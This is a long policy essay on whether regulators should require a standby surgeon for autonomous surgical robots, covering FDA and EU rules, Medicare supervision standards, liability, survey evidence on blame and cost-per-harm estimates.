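Stenting is a better guide to when a standby rule might be relaxed. The rate of emergency bypass had fallen from one patient in ten to fewer than one in 500 before these trials, and C-PORT E then needed nearly 19,000 patients. Surgeons have no comparable record for autonomous soft-tissue operations on people, so they don't yet know how often a surgeon would have to step in.

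Sedasys resembles an autonomous robot more closely, because a machine acted while a dedicated person supervised it and a specialist waited nearby. But Sedasys could usually make the patient safer by stopping, because propofol wears off within minutes and staff can support the patient's breathing until then. Stopping a surgical robot doesn't remove a clip from the wrong duct or close a torn artery.

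The FDA's plan for lifting the condition would still be worth copying. Regulators could define a rescue in advance, let hospitals use the robot with a surgeon on standby, and relax the condition only if rescues proved rare enough. They would need to base the limit on how badly patients fare when help is late. One rescue in 1,000 might be far too many if most of those patients would otherwise die. Regulators would also have to consider who pays for such a large study, since a company may abandon its product while the condition is still limiting sales.

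Hospitals can learn more from telesurgery about the standby team than about the robot. A lost connection is obvious to everyone in the room, unlike a clip on the wrong duct, so a good record of handling lost connections would reveal little about wrong decisions by software. But hospitals that already offer telesurgery could measure how long a local surgeon needs to take over an operation that someone else has begun, by recording the time from each lost connection to the moment the local surgeon has control. They could also record how much the patient bled in between.

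## What do the rules require now, and who is blamed when harm occurs?

No rule in American federal law or EU law appears to mention a standby surgeon for autonomous surgery. The closest existing model is an American payment rule that requires surgeons who supervise trainees to be present for the critical parts of an operation and "immediately available" for the rest. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of many surgical robots from August 2028, but the overseer need not be a surgeon. In a large international survey, a third of people held a surgeon most responsible for harm even when the surgeon had only referred the patient to an autonomous robot.

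### Who decides what in the United States

The FDA decides whether a company may sell a surgical robot and for which uses, but mostly not who has to be in the room. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Unsupported Safety Warning Regarding Surgical Robots for Cancer Treatment*, which criticises the agency, points out that federal device law does not "limit or interfere with" a clinician's authority to use a legally marketed device on a patient.

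States license doctors, and hospitals decide which surgeons may do which operations, a permission known as privileges. In its guide to robot-assisted surgery, the FDA leaves doctors and hospitals to ensure that surgeons have the right training and credentials. Insurers decide what they will pay for. The largest is Medicare, the federal programme for people over 65 and some disabled people.

All of these arrangements assume that a person is operating. Medicare, for example, requires that qualified physicians perform the operations at outpatient surgery centres, and a robot can't hold a licence or privileges. A hospital that wanted to use an autonomous robot would probably have to name a surgeon as the one performing the operation. It is unclear how far away that surgeon could be.

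The FDA can still influence staffing through the conditions it attaches to an approval, as it did when it required an anaesthesia professional on site for Sedasys. That machine went through premarket approval, the route for high-risk devices, in which the maker must show directly that the device is safe and effective. Most surgical robots today take an easier route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Yang and colleagues expected in 2017 that some future robots would need premarket approval, and Agler, an FDA official, said in August 2026 that adding autonomy to a moderate-risk device may make it necessary.

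Manufacturers may find it hard to use the easier route for a robot that operates by itself. One of the FDA's product definitions describes instruments "controlled by a qualified surgeon", which would exclude a robot without one. The Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES) argues more broadly that the whole system of device classes was designed for tools with fixed functions and is poorly suited to machines that combine hardware and AI.

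### The FDA's draft guidance and the December workshop

In September 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on what makers of surgical robots should submit before they can sell them. It seems to be the agency's first formal guidance on the subject, according to Medmarc. *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the 50-page draft covers system stability, latency (the delay between the surgeon's movement and the robot's), control of the instruments' position, the camera picture, software, cybersecurity, clinical data, labelling and training.

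Several of these topics concern failures. A robot that responds late or loses its picture can injure a patient. Labelling and training are the maker's main ways to tell a team how to undock the arms and convert. But the FDA guidance is addressed to manufacturers, and its recommendations aren't legally binding. Even if the manual describes how to convert, only the hospital can make sure that someone in the room knows how to do it.

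The FDA's draft covers robots under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner. It excludes autonomous robots and those operated from outside the operating room, though the FDA says some of its recommendations may be relevant to them. The dispute over whether a surgeon should have to stand by is about these excluded robots.

Industry and patient groups have asked the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements in its draft guidance, make the draft consistent with its other guidance, and answer questions about animal testing and simulation, according to RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*. The last request affects how makers test their robots for unexpected events, but none of the requests is about staffing.

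The FDA took up the excluded robots at a public workshop on 2 and 3 December 2026. Its announcement, *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026), invited manufacturers, clinicians, patients and the public to share their experience of such devices and help the agency evaluate benefits and risks. The agenda included terminology, technical questions and considerations for future policy. The workshop collected opinions, so it didn't change hospitals' obligations.

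More guidance should follow fairly soon. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that surgical robots are among the FDA's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October. This probably refers to a final version of the September draft. Guidance on autonomous robots is likely to take longer, because in December the agency was still asking what to call them.

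### How available is "immediately available"?

In teaching hospitals, residents (qualified doctors who are training as surgeons) do parts of many operations. Medicare pays the senior surgeon's fee only if that surgeon was present for all the critical parts and immediately available throughout. The senior surgeon decides which parts are critical, and usually need not be present while the resident opens and closes the patient.

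For gallbladder removal, the critical parts would surely include identifying the duct and artery and clipping them. Under a similar rule for an autonomous robot, a surgeon would have to be in the room when a wrong decision would do the most damage, but could leave for some of the rest of the operation. This would protect patients less well against surprises, such as a vessel tearing during a routine step.

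Medicare's manual defines "immediately available" mainly by what a surgeon may not be doing. A teaching surgeon who has left the room can't be performing another procedure, unless another qualified surgeon has agreed to help the resident if needed. Surgeons may overlap two operations if the critical parts don't coincide. If a surgeon is responsible for three at once, Medicare pays no surgeon's fee for any of them.

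The manual doesn't set a limit in minutes or metres. In guidance on a different rule, for hospital outpatient treatment, Medicare acknowledged that it had not defined "immediate" by time or distance, but said the supervising doctor must be close enough to intervene right away. The American College of Surgeons defines an immediately available surgeon as one who can be paged and can return to the operating room at once, which still leaves hospitals to decide how far away is too far. Hospitals might therefore differ on whether a surgeon whose office is three minutes' walk away is close enough. By the earlier estimates for the gallbladder case, that surgeon would take about five minutes to first grip the bleeding artery.

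Medicare's supervision rule is stricter when a resident does an endoscopic examination, such as a colonoscopy. The teaching doctor must be present from the moment the endoscope goes in until it comes out, and watching on a monitor in another room doesn't count. Endoscopic surgery follows the more flexible surgical rule, but the teaching doctor must still be in the room to count as present.

The rule has consequences for hospitals that ignore it. In 2022 Massachusetts General Hospital agreed to pay $14.6 million to settle a whistleblower's allegations that it had billed public insurers for operations in which trainees worked without proper supervision because their senior surgeons were in other operating rooms. But the rule is a condition of payment and doesn't directly prohibit a surgeon from leaving.

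Applying the same "immediately available" requirement to a robot would give patients less protection than they have now. When a teaching surgeon steps out, a resident with surgical training stays at the table. If an artery starts bleeding, the resident can press on it, explain what happened and keep treating the patient until the senior surgeon returns. A robot that has stopped can do little of this. A rule for autonomous surgery that used the same phrase would therefore also need to require someone at the bedside who can control bleeding, or set a much shorter response time.

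### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the maker of a "high-risk" AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar. This is difficult with a surgical robot, which may be holding a bleeding vessel when somebody presses the button.

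Article 26 requires whoever uses the system, which would usually be the hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

Under the Act, AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if it is a safety component or the device itself, and if an independent body has to assess the device before it goes on sale. Surgical robots normally need such an assessment, so an autonomous one that relied on AI would almost certainly be covered. A da Vinci without AI would not be covered. A robot that mills bone by following a fixed program that engineers wrote probably wouldn't be either, even though it cuts by itself, because the Act regulates AI and not autonomous movement.

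These duties were due to start for medical devices in August 2027, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028. Robots already on the market by then will generally be exempt unless their makers change the design significantly. In December 2025, as part of a revision of medical device law, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the Act, where Article 14 would apply to them only through later device rules. If legislators adopt that change, the date for surgical robots could move again.

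It's unclear whether a standby surgeon would satisfy Article 14, and no court has yet had to decide. A surgeon in an office down the corridor isn't watching for anomalies, so they could hardly be the only overseer. But the Act doesn't require the overseer to be a surgeon, to be in the room or to be able to finish the operation by hand. A hospital might argue that a trained technician with a stop button provides the oversight and that the surgeon on call is an extra precaution. A court could reply that oversight of an operation isn't effective if the overseer can't tell the bile duct from the duct next to it. The competence requirement in Article 26 seems to favour the second view.

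The EU divides regulatory authority much as the US does. Its Medical Devices Regulation governs the robot's safety but lets national governments restrict the use of a particular device to certain professionals or institutions. A member state could therefore require a standby surgeon without waiting for EU legislation.

### Five injured patients

Jamjoom and colleagues ran the iRobotSurgeon survey throughout 2020, recruiting people through social media and on Mechanical Turk, where they paid $1 per response. They received 2,191 complete responses from 78 countries. Each person read five stories in which a patient was harmed and chose whether the surgeon, the robot's manufacturer, the hospital or somebody else was most responsible. Some of the shares in the table below come from subtracting the published figures from the totals.

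| What happened | Blamed the surgeon | Blamed the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| A surgeon operating remotely cuts a major vessel and can't stop the bleeding with the robot; a support surgeon in the room does | 68% (the remote surgeon) | 8% |
| A robotic telescope gives the wrong location for a vessel, and the surgeon cuts it | At most 30% | 70% |
| A robot puts a spinal screw in the wrong place, although the supervising surgeon had programmed it correctly | 24% | 63% |
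| A robot replaces a hip as planned under a surgeon's supervision, but the patient has worse pain | 46% | 14% |
| A robot operating on pancreatic cancer can't manage a complication; a surgeon had referred the patient | 33% | 37% |

In the last story, another 23% blamed the hospital. Jamjoom and colleagues conclude that people blame surgeons less as robots make more of the decisions, but only up to a point, and that there is no consensus about fully autonomous robots.

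The kind of failure seems to have mattered at least as much as autonomy. The sharpest change is between the first two stories, which the researchers place at the same level of autonomy because the surgeon makes the decisions in both. The robot worked in the first story but gave false information in the second. Respondents also blamed the surgeon supervising the hip replacement far more than the one supervising the spinal robot, even though the hip robot was more autonomous. The hip robot did what it was supposed to do, so respondents may have blamed the surgeon for recommending the operation.

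The same problem affects the result for pancreatic cancer. The researchers describe the surgeon as having no part in the decisions, but in the story the surgeon referred the patient. Some of the 33% may have thought that a doctor who sends a patient to a robot should be held responsible for that choice, which isn't unreasonable.

Respondents could choose only one party, even if they wanted to divide the blame. Of the 811 who chose "another party", 308 commented that nobody was responsible and 166 that more than one party was. The sample was also not representative of any of the 78 countries. Health care workers were somewhat more likely than others to blame surgeons and less likely to blame the robot's maker, but personal characteristics explained very little of the overall variation.

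The first story includes something close to a standby surgeon, the support surgeon who stops the bleeding. A quarter of respondents blamed the support surgeon, the hospital or somebody else, so the share who blamed the support surgeon must be lower. This is mildly encouraging for surgeons who take on the standby role. But the support surgeon was already in the operating room and controlled the bleeding, and another surgeon had plainly caused it. Nobody asked what people would think of a standby surgeon who arrived after five minutes to find that a robot had made the mistake.

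### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when a complex automated system fails, which protects the technology's reputation. This person is usually the one nearest the machine and may have had little control over what it did.

In a well-known example from Arizona in 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road. The software had failed to classify her correctly, and Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever the computer was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The safety driver, whose phone had been streaming a television show, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She deserved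 some of the blame because she had neglected her only task. But Uber had asked her to watch a machine that hardly ever needs help, a job people are known to do badly.

The iRobotSurgeon results only partly support the idea. Jamjoom and colleagues see the blame placed on surgeons in the two most autonomous cases as evidence for it. But when a robot had clearly malfunctioned, roughly two-thirds of respondents blamed the manufacturer, even with a surgeon supervising. People seem willing to blame the company when they can see that its machine was at fault. The surgeon is more likely to be blamed when the cause is unclear, as it might be if an autonomous robot clips the wrong duct in unusual anatomy and a standby surgeon spends ten minutes trying to repair the damage.

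A standby surgeon is also likely to have done something that looks like a mistake, such as arriving late, misreading the screen, or hesitating because the robot seemed to be recovering. Jamjoom and colleagues cite research on cars in which people blamed the human driver more than the machine when the two shared control and both made an error. A standby surgeon could similarly get most of the blame for an injury that was already unavoidable when the surgeon was called.

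American law can shift responsibility in the same direction. Under the "learned intermediary" doctrine, a manufacturer that has given the doctor adequate information about a device's risks has limited liability to the patient, because the doctor is responsible for weighing those risks. Good labelling and training therefore help to protect the company as well as patients. If a manual states that a surgeon must be able to take over at any time, the company could point to that sentence after an accident, even if no one could have taken over in time.

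Courts don't always excuse the manufacturer. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical*, a surgeon had used a da Vinci robot to remove a man's prostate. It was the surgeon's first such operation without an experienced colleague supervising. The surgeon had to convert to open surgery, and the patient had serious complications. In 2017 the Supreme Court of Washington State ruled that Intuitive had a duty to warn the hospital that bought the robot, and that warning the surgeon was not enough. A hospital that knows the risks can refuse to let an unprepared surgeon operate, and could also refuse to put one on standby.

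Stricter regulation of autonomous robots could leave surgeons more exposed to lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that premarket approval blocks many state-law claims that a device's design or labelling was unsafe. Manufacturers have much less protection for devices cleared through 510(k). If autonomy moves surgical robots from 510(k) to premarket approval, an injured patient may find it harder to sue the manufacturer and have to focus their claims on the surgeon and the hospital.

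The EU is moving the other way. Its new product liability rules apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. They explicitly cover software and allow a court to presume that a product was defective when its technical complexity makes the defect excessively hard for the patient to prove. A patient injured by an autonomous robot would have a better chance of recovering damages from its maker, and less reason to sue a surgeon.

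Negligence law already gives a standby surgeon some protection, because courts compare the surgeon's actions with what a reasonable surgeon would have done in the same position, with the same information and the same few minutes to act. To rely on that, the surgeon needs a record of when the alarm sounded, what the staff said and what the robot had done by then. Most of that would be in the robot's log, which the hospital or the manufacturer would normally hold. A surgeon who agrees to stand by would be wise to get two things in writing: a right of access to the log and the response time the hospital expects.

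## Should a surgeon on standby be required?

Most surgeons, engineers and patients who have given a view on autonomous surgery want a doctor to supervise the whole operation, which is more than a standby surgeon provides. Few argue for having no surgeon available, unless the patient would otherwise get no operation. A standby rule would probably be worth its cost if serious events happened in about five in 1,000 operations. The case weakens quickly if these events become rarer, or if most are errors that nobody notices.

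### Who wants what

*Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics*, written mainly by surgeons and engineers in London, gives three reasons for keeping a surgeon in charge: liability would be unclear if a person and an algorithm shared the work, software trained on past cases will struggle with emergencies, and the surgeon usually understands the operation best. The paper proposes that AI should offer options, each with its estimated chance of success, and that the surgeon should choose one and carry it out. Prokar Dasgupta, a professor of robotic surgery at King's College London, told epocrates that "human surgeons must continue to be the chief decision-makers".

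*Robotic assisted surgery* (2025), from the Royal College of Surgeons of England, raises a more basic concern, that nobody has clearly described who is responsible for what, even in today's robot-assisted surgery. In *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns*, published in the American College of Surgeons' magazine, Lenworth Jacobs (2026) calls for standards like those in aviation. This is his own view, not the College's, and he doesn't say where the surgeon should be. When Jacobs had major surgery, he found it comforting to see his surgeon just before and after the operation, but a standby rule wouldn't guarantee those visits.

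*At the cutting edge*, a paper on autonomous surgery, comes closest to recommending a surgeon on standby. It calls for protocols that let a surgical team take over if the robot's failure forces a conversion.

İnam, Kahvecioğlu and Okay (2026), in *Multidisciplinary Expert Perspectives on a Conceptual Autonomous Mini Surgical Robot*, interviewed three gynaecologists, two anaesthetists, two nurses and three engineers about a robot that nobody has built. It would crawl through the cervix into the womb and cut out a polyp, or place an implant to block a fallopian tube. One gynaecologist said a fully autonomous system could be risky when complications arose and that "physician supervision should always remain active". Another said a robot should never make critical decisions without a physician's approval. The engineers talked more about safety algorithms, sensors and legal standards.

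These answers are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers had told everyone beforehand that a physician would watch the robot continuously, approve each irreversible step and be able to stop it, so the experts were partly agreeing with the design described to them. Nobody appears to have asked whether a doctor in the next room would be enough. The paper also quotes three different nurses, although it says it interviewed two.

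Engineers elsewhere say much the same. *Final Report for the Workshop on Robotics & AI in Medicine* (Wachs, 2026) describes a meeting of surgeons, engineers, companies and US research agencies in Indianapolis. Participants thought the most realistic model for the near future was for robots to do limited tasks under a surgeon's supervision, and they expected people to go on leading complex soft-tissue surgery. The organisers held the meeting to launch a research centre for medical robots, so any bias would probably be towards optimism about autonomy.

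The companies that Kelly covered are preparing for telesurgery, which keeps a surgeon at the controls, but Elon Musk is much bolder. According to Future Medicine's *Three Years to Redundancy?*, by a doctor in surgical training, he gave a figure of three years for Optimus, the humanoid robot that Tesla is developing, and called applying to medical school "pointless". *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in General Surgery* raises the possibility that AI might one day remove the need for human supervision, but also asks whether people should ever be fully excluded.

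Surgeons have an interest in a rule that requires a surgeon to stand by. Some also have a financial interest in the robots, and Jacobs cites a study that linked industry payments to greater use of robotic surgery. Patients have neither interest, and all 50 interviewed in Nashville expected a surgeon in the room.

### The case for a requirement

The main reason to require a standby surgeon is to rescue the patient in an emergency, which a robot that is excellent at routine surgery may handle badly. By the earlier estimates, a surgeon elsewhere in the building could arrive in time to treat a small bleeding artery, but not a torn major vessel.

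A second decision-maker can also make things worse. *Evolving surgical teams* cites research in which teams of a person and an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, particularly when making decisions. That is a good reason to worry about a supervisor who keeps interrupting a robot that is working well, but it is less of a concern with a standby surgeon, who normally arrives after the robot has had a problem.

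Patients' wishes are a less straightforward argument for a requirement. If the Nashville patients' wishes justify a rule, it is one that requires a surgeon in the room, not just nearby. Wu and colleagues also found that participants wanted patients to "decide for themselves" about the robot and to be able to opt out. A universal requirement would prevent patients from choosing to go without a standby surgeon. On the other hand, few patients can judge a robot's safety, and Wu and colleagues cite research in which people's acceptance of risky new procedures depended partly on how the procedures were regulated. Patients may reasonably want a regulator to set a minimum standard so that they don't have to work out what is safe enough before an operation.

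Ethicists add that somebody should answer for the result. *The ethical landscape of robot-assisted surgery*, a systematic review, describes the fear of a "responsibility gap", in which a patient is harmed and nobody can be held responsible. This problem hardly arises with a da Vinci robot. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* points out that the surgeon controls the robot and is therefore responsible for the result.

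Naming a standby surgeon mostly doesn't close the responsibility gap for an autonomous robot. According to the systematic review, responsibility depends mainly on having meaningful control over the device. A surgeon who was doing paperwork while the robot clipped the wrong duct had no control over the clip. The surgeon who recommended the robot and approved the plan can answer for those choices, and the hospital and the manufacturer can answer for theirs. Accountability is therefore a good reason to name a responsible surgeon for every operation, but it gives little reason to keep a surgeon nearby.

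The last argument for requiring a standby surgeon is caution, since nobody yet knows how often a surgeon would have to intervene when a robot operates autonomously. Supporters of autonomous surgery also have reason to be careful, because the participants in Indianapolis expected the public to reject even a statistically better robot after a single visible failure.

But requiring a standby surgeon as a temporary precaution can make it harder to collect the evidence needed to end the requirement. If a surgeon steps in early, nobody finds out whether the robot would have recovered. The simplest solution is to count every takeover as a failure of the robot. This overestimates how often the robot needs a surgeon, but it gives a safe upper limit. Independent reviewers could then check the recordings and exclude the takeovers that were plainly unnecessary.

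### False reassurance and misplaced blame

A standby surgeon who can't help may be worse than none, because patients and staff will rely on the arrangement. STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 19 surgeons looked at still pictures from robotic gallbladder removals. Each picture came with a mock AI's suggestion about where to cut. The surgeons accepted 76.9% of the correct suggestions and 60.6% of the wrong ones.

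Their approval was therefore weak evidence that a suggestion was right. If an AI were wrong 5% of the time and surgeons responded to it the same way, about 4% of the suggestions they approved would still be wrong, and they would have rejected nearly a quarter of the correct ones. Surgeons may do better in a real operation, where they can see the tissue move and know that the patient's health depends on the answer. The experiment also concerns errors that are hard to see, so it has little bearing on a visibly bleeding artery.

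The unannounced drills and fuller disclosure suggested earlier would deal with much of this problem, and even an imperfect standby surgeon will save some patients. But a rule that only requires hospitals to list a surgeon on a rota gives them no reason to run the drills or disclose more.

The same surgeon may also become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a machine they didn't control. Legislators could protect standby surgeons from liability for what the robot did before they arrived. That seems fair, but it undercuts the argument from accountability, since a surgeon protected from blame for the robot's error can't also answer for it. It would make more sense to hold standby surgeons responsible for their own response, from the moment they're called, and to hold the people who built the robot and chose to use it responsible for its decisions.

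### What does it cost to prevent one serious harm?

Suppose that serious events happen in 5 of every 1,000 autonomous operations, and that having a standby surgeon raises the chance of rescue by 40 percentage points. The surgeon then prevents 2 serious harms per 1,000 operations. If standby costs $1,000 per operation, the hospital spends $1 million to prevent those two, or $500,000 each. As a formula:

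cost per harm averted = cost of standby per operation ÷ (serious events per operation × increase in the chance of rescue)

All of these figures are invented, because nobody has the real ones for autonomous surgery. They are still useful for showing which inputs matter.

| Change to the starting figures | Harms averted per 1,000 operations | Cost per harm averted |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2 | $500,000 |
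| Serious events are ten times rarer | 0.2 | $5 million |
| Standby raises the chance of rescue by only 10 points | 0.5 | $2 million |
| One surgeon covers four operating rooms, at $250 per operation | 2 | $125,000 |
| Unnecessary takeovers seriously harm one patient in 1,000 | 1 | $1 million |

Sharing one standby surgeon among four operations is the cheapest improvement, and at these rates it reduces safety only slightly. When one operation goes wrong, there is only about a 1.5% chance that any of the other three also has a serious event, and the surgeon would be needed in two places only if the events overlapped. A power cut is the exception, because it could stop all four robots at once.

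Whether preventing a serious harm is worth $500,000 depends on what counts as serious. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at more than $13 million, so by that standard even $5 million is worth paying to save a life. American health economists often use a stricter limit of about $100,000 to $150,000 for each year of healthy life gained. If a rescue gives the patient ten more healthy years, the starting figures work out to $50,000 a year, well within that limit, but if events are ten times rarer, the cost rises to $500,000 a year, which exceeds it. A rule that mostly prevented short hospital stays would fail both tests.

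The kind of event matters as much as the number. Suppose three of the five events are bleeds, where standby raises the chance of rescue by 60 percentage points, and two are silent errors, such as a clip on the wrong duct, where it adds only 10. The surgeon still prevents 2 harms per 1,000 operations (1.8 from bleeding and 0.2 from silent errors). If engineers then taught the robot to control every bleed by itself, the number of events would fall by 60%, but the number of harms the surgeon prevents would fall by 90%, and the cost per harm prevented would rise to $5 million. A regulator who counted only events would think standby was still fairly useful.

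The same method can compare standby with a surgeon who stays in the room. If keeping the surgeon there costs $3,000 per operation and raises the chance of rescue by 60 percentage points, it prevents 3 harms per 1,000 operations at an average of $1 million each. But standby would prevent two of those three harms, so the hospital pays an extra $2 million to prevent the third. The surgeon in the room is therefore worse value than the average suggests, unless being there also helps to catch silent errors.

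### Where the alternative is no operation

The calculation so far assumes that the patient has the operation either way, but requiring a standby surgeon can prevent some operations. Suppose that 20 patients in every 1,000 go without surgery because no surgeon is free to stand by, and that this raises each one's risk of serious harm by ten percentage points. The rule then causes two harms, which cancels out the two it prevents. Almost no one would go without surgery in a city hospital with many surgeons, but everyone might in a district with none.

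*Evolving surgical teams* puts the worldwide shortage at about 143 million operations a year. *SutureBot* (2025), an engineering paper on robotic stitching, estimates that 67% of the world's people lack access to surgical care and that the United States will be short of 10,100 to 19,900 surgical specialists by 2036. It suggests that robots with more autonomy could help existing surgeons do more, but it also warns against automating too early and reports that its own robots perform well below expert surgeons. A panel covered by Medtech Insight's *Expert Panel On Surgical Robotics Expects Autonomous Systems To Democratize Surgery* went further and called autonomous robots the way to bring surgery to the whole world.

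However, a robot doesn't solve most of the problems of a place without surgeons. Jacobs says that a robotic system often costs more than $1 million, plus large maintenance fees, and *Evolving surgical teams* notes that the health systems that would benefit most can't afford them. A clinic also needs reliable electricity, sterile instruments, blood and someone who can give an anaesthetic. A place with all of these but no surgeon must be fairly unusual, and the money for the robot might be better spent on training one. Poor countries also have reason to fear "ethics dumping", in which companies test products where the rules are weaker than at home.

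For a patient who has no surgeon, an unattended robot should be compared with the best alternative they could actually get. Suppose someone in a remote clinic has a 20% risk of serious harm without an operation and a 5% risk with an unattended robot. The robot is the better choice, even though a 5% risk would be unacceptable in a hospital where surgeons achieve 1%. But if a helicopter can take the patient to those surgeons and the whole trip carries a 3% risk, the helicopter is the better choice. An exemption should therefore depend on whether the patient can reach a surgeon in time. If it depended only on whether the clinic employs one, a hospital could qualify by not hiring surgeons.

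On a battlefield, evacuation may be impossible and an enemy may jam the connection to a remote surgeon. The Indianapolis participants therefore imagined robots that could guide a medic without a signal, for example by projecting instructions onto the patient's body. They were doubtful about full autonomy even there, because wounds are chaotic, there is little good data to train on, and a robot must not learn by trial and error on someone who may die. Agler gives a more modest precedent, ventilators that adjust themselves so staff can look after more patients in a pandemic.

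The participants also suggested having one remote expert direct several robots when there are many casualties. This would let a scarce surgeon cover more patients, but it makes it more likely that two will need help at once. If each robot needs the expert a tenth of the time, two or more of five robots will need help at once about 8% of the time, and two or more of ten robots about 26% of the time. Working across borders would also create legal problems. An article from the American College of Surgeons raises the question of which country's law would apply if a surgeon in France operated on a patient in India, and the same question would apply to a remote standby surgeon. An army could settle this for its own medics more easily than two civilian hospitals could.

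### Five possible rules

| Rule | What it does well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A surgeon always in the room | Gives patients what they say they want, and the fastest rescue | Saves little of the surgeon's time, and attention may drift |
| A maximum response time | Inspectors can test it | Nobody starts the clock for an error that nobody notices |
| Standby graded by risk | Puts surgeons where they are most useful | Someone has to draw the lines, and patients vary |
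| A requirement that lapses | Rewards good evidence | Software may change after the tests |
| The patient's choice after disclosure | Respects people who see the risk differently | Fails if there is no real alternative |

Keeping a surgeon in the room is the natural rule for the first operations on people. The surgeon's time would cost about as much as it does now, but those operations are experiments and aren't meant to save staff time. The rule becomes harder to defend after thousands of uneventful cases, when the surgeon has little to do and may be slow to notice trouble.

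Any required response time should count from the start of the emergency rather than from the call for help. If staff hesitate for three minutes before calling, a surgeon who arrives five minutes after the call arrives eight minutes after the bleeding began. The limit should also vary with the operation, since a limit short enough for surgery near a large artery would be needlessly strict for a minor skin procedure.

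Grading by risk looks like the best way to allocate scarce surgeons. The workshop's list of promising procedures gives a rough starting point. Autonomy is expected to come first to bone surgery, needle biopsies and other work where the anatomy is predictable, and last to cutting soft tissue and controlling bleeding. But a procedure's average risk isn't enough to go on, because a patient with a scarred abdomen may need a surgeon in the room for an operation that is simple in most people. Risk also varies between the steps of an operation, so a hospital could bring the surgeon in before the robot clips or cuts anything important, much as teaching hospitals do for trainees.

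Letting the requirement lapse once there is enough evidence would follow the example of heart stenting, where two trials came before wider acceptance of working without surgeons on site. If the regulator wanted to be 95% sure that patients need a rescue in fewer than one operation in 2,000, the robot would have to complete about 6,000 operations without one. That is feasible for a common operation such as gallbladder removal, but perhaps never for a rare one. A large software update could make the old results unreliable, so the regulator would have to decide which changes bring the requirement back. It should also lift the requirement only for the kinds of patient included in the evidence.

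Patient choice works best when added to one of the other rules. Patients can reasonably accept a little more risk if they are told exactly where the surgeon will be and could have the same operation elsewhere without a long wait, but someone with a burst appendix at three in the morning has no time to look for another hospital. If hospitals took $1,000 off the bill for patients who gave up standby, poorer patients would take more of the risk, and it would be hard to tell how freely they had chosen it.

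The most defensible arrangement for ordinary hospitals seems to be starting with a surgeon in the room, moving lower-risk operations to tested standby as results come in, and dropping the standby requirement where rescues prove rare enough. Remote clinics and armies would need a separate exemption, which should end whenever a surgeon comes within reach.
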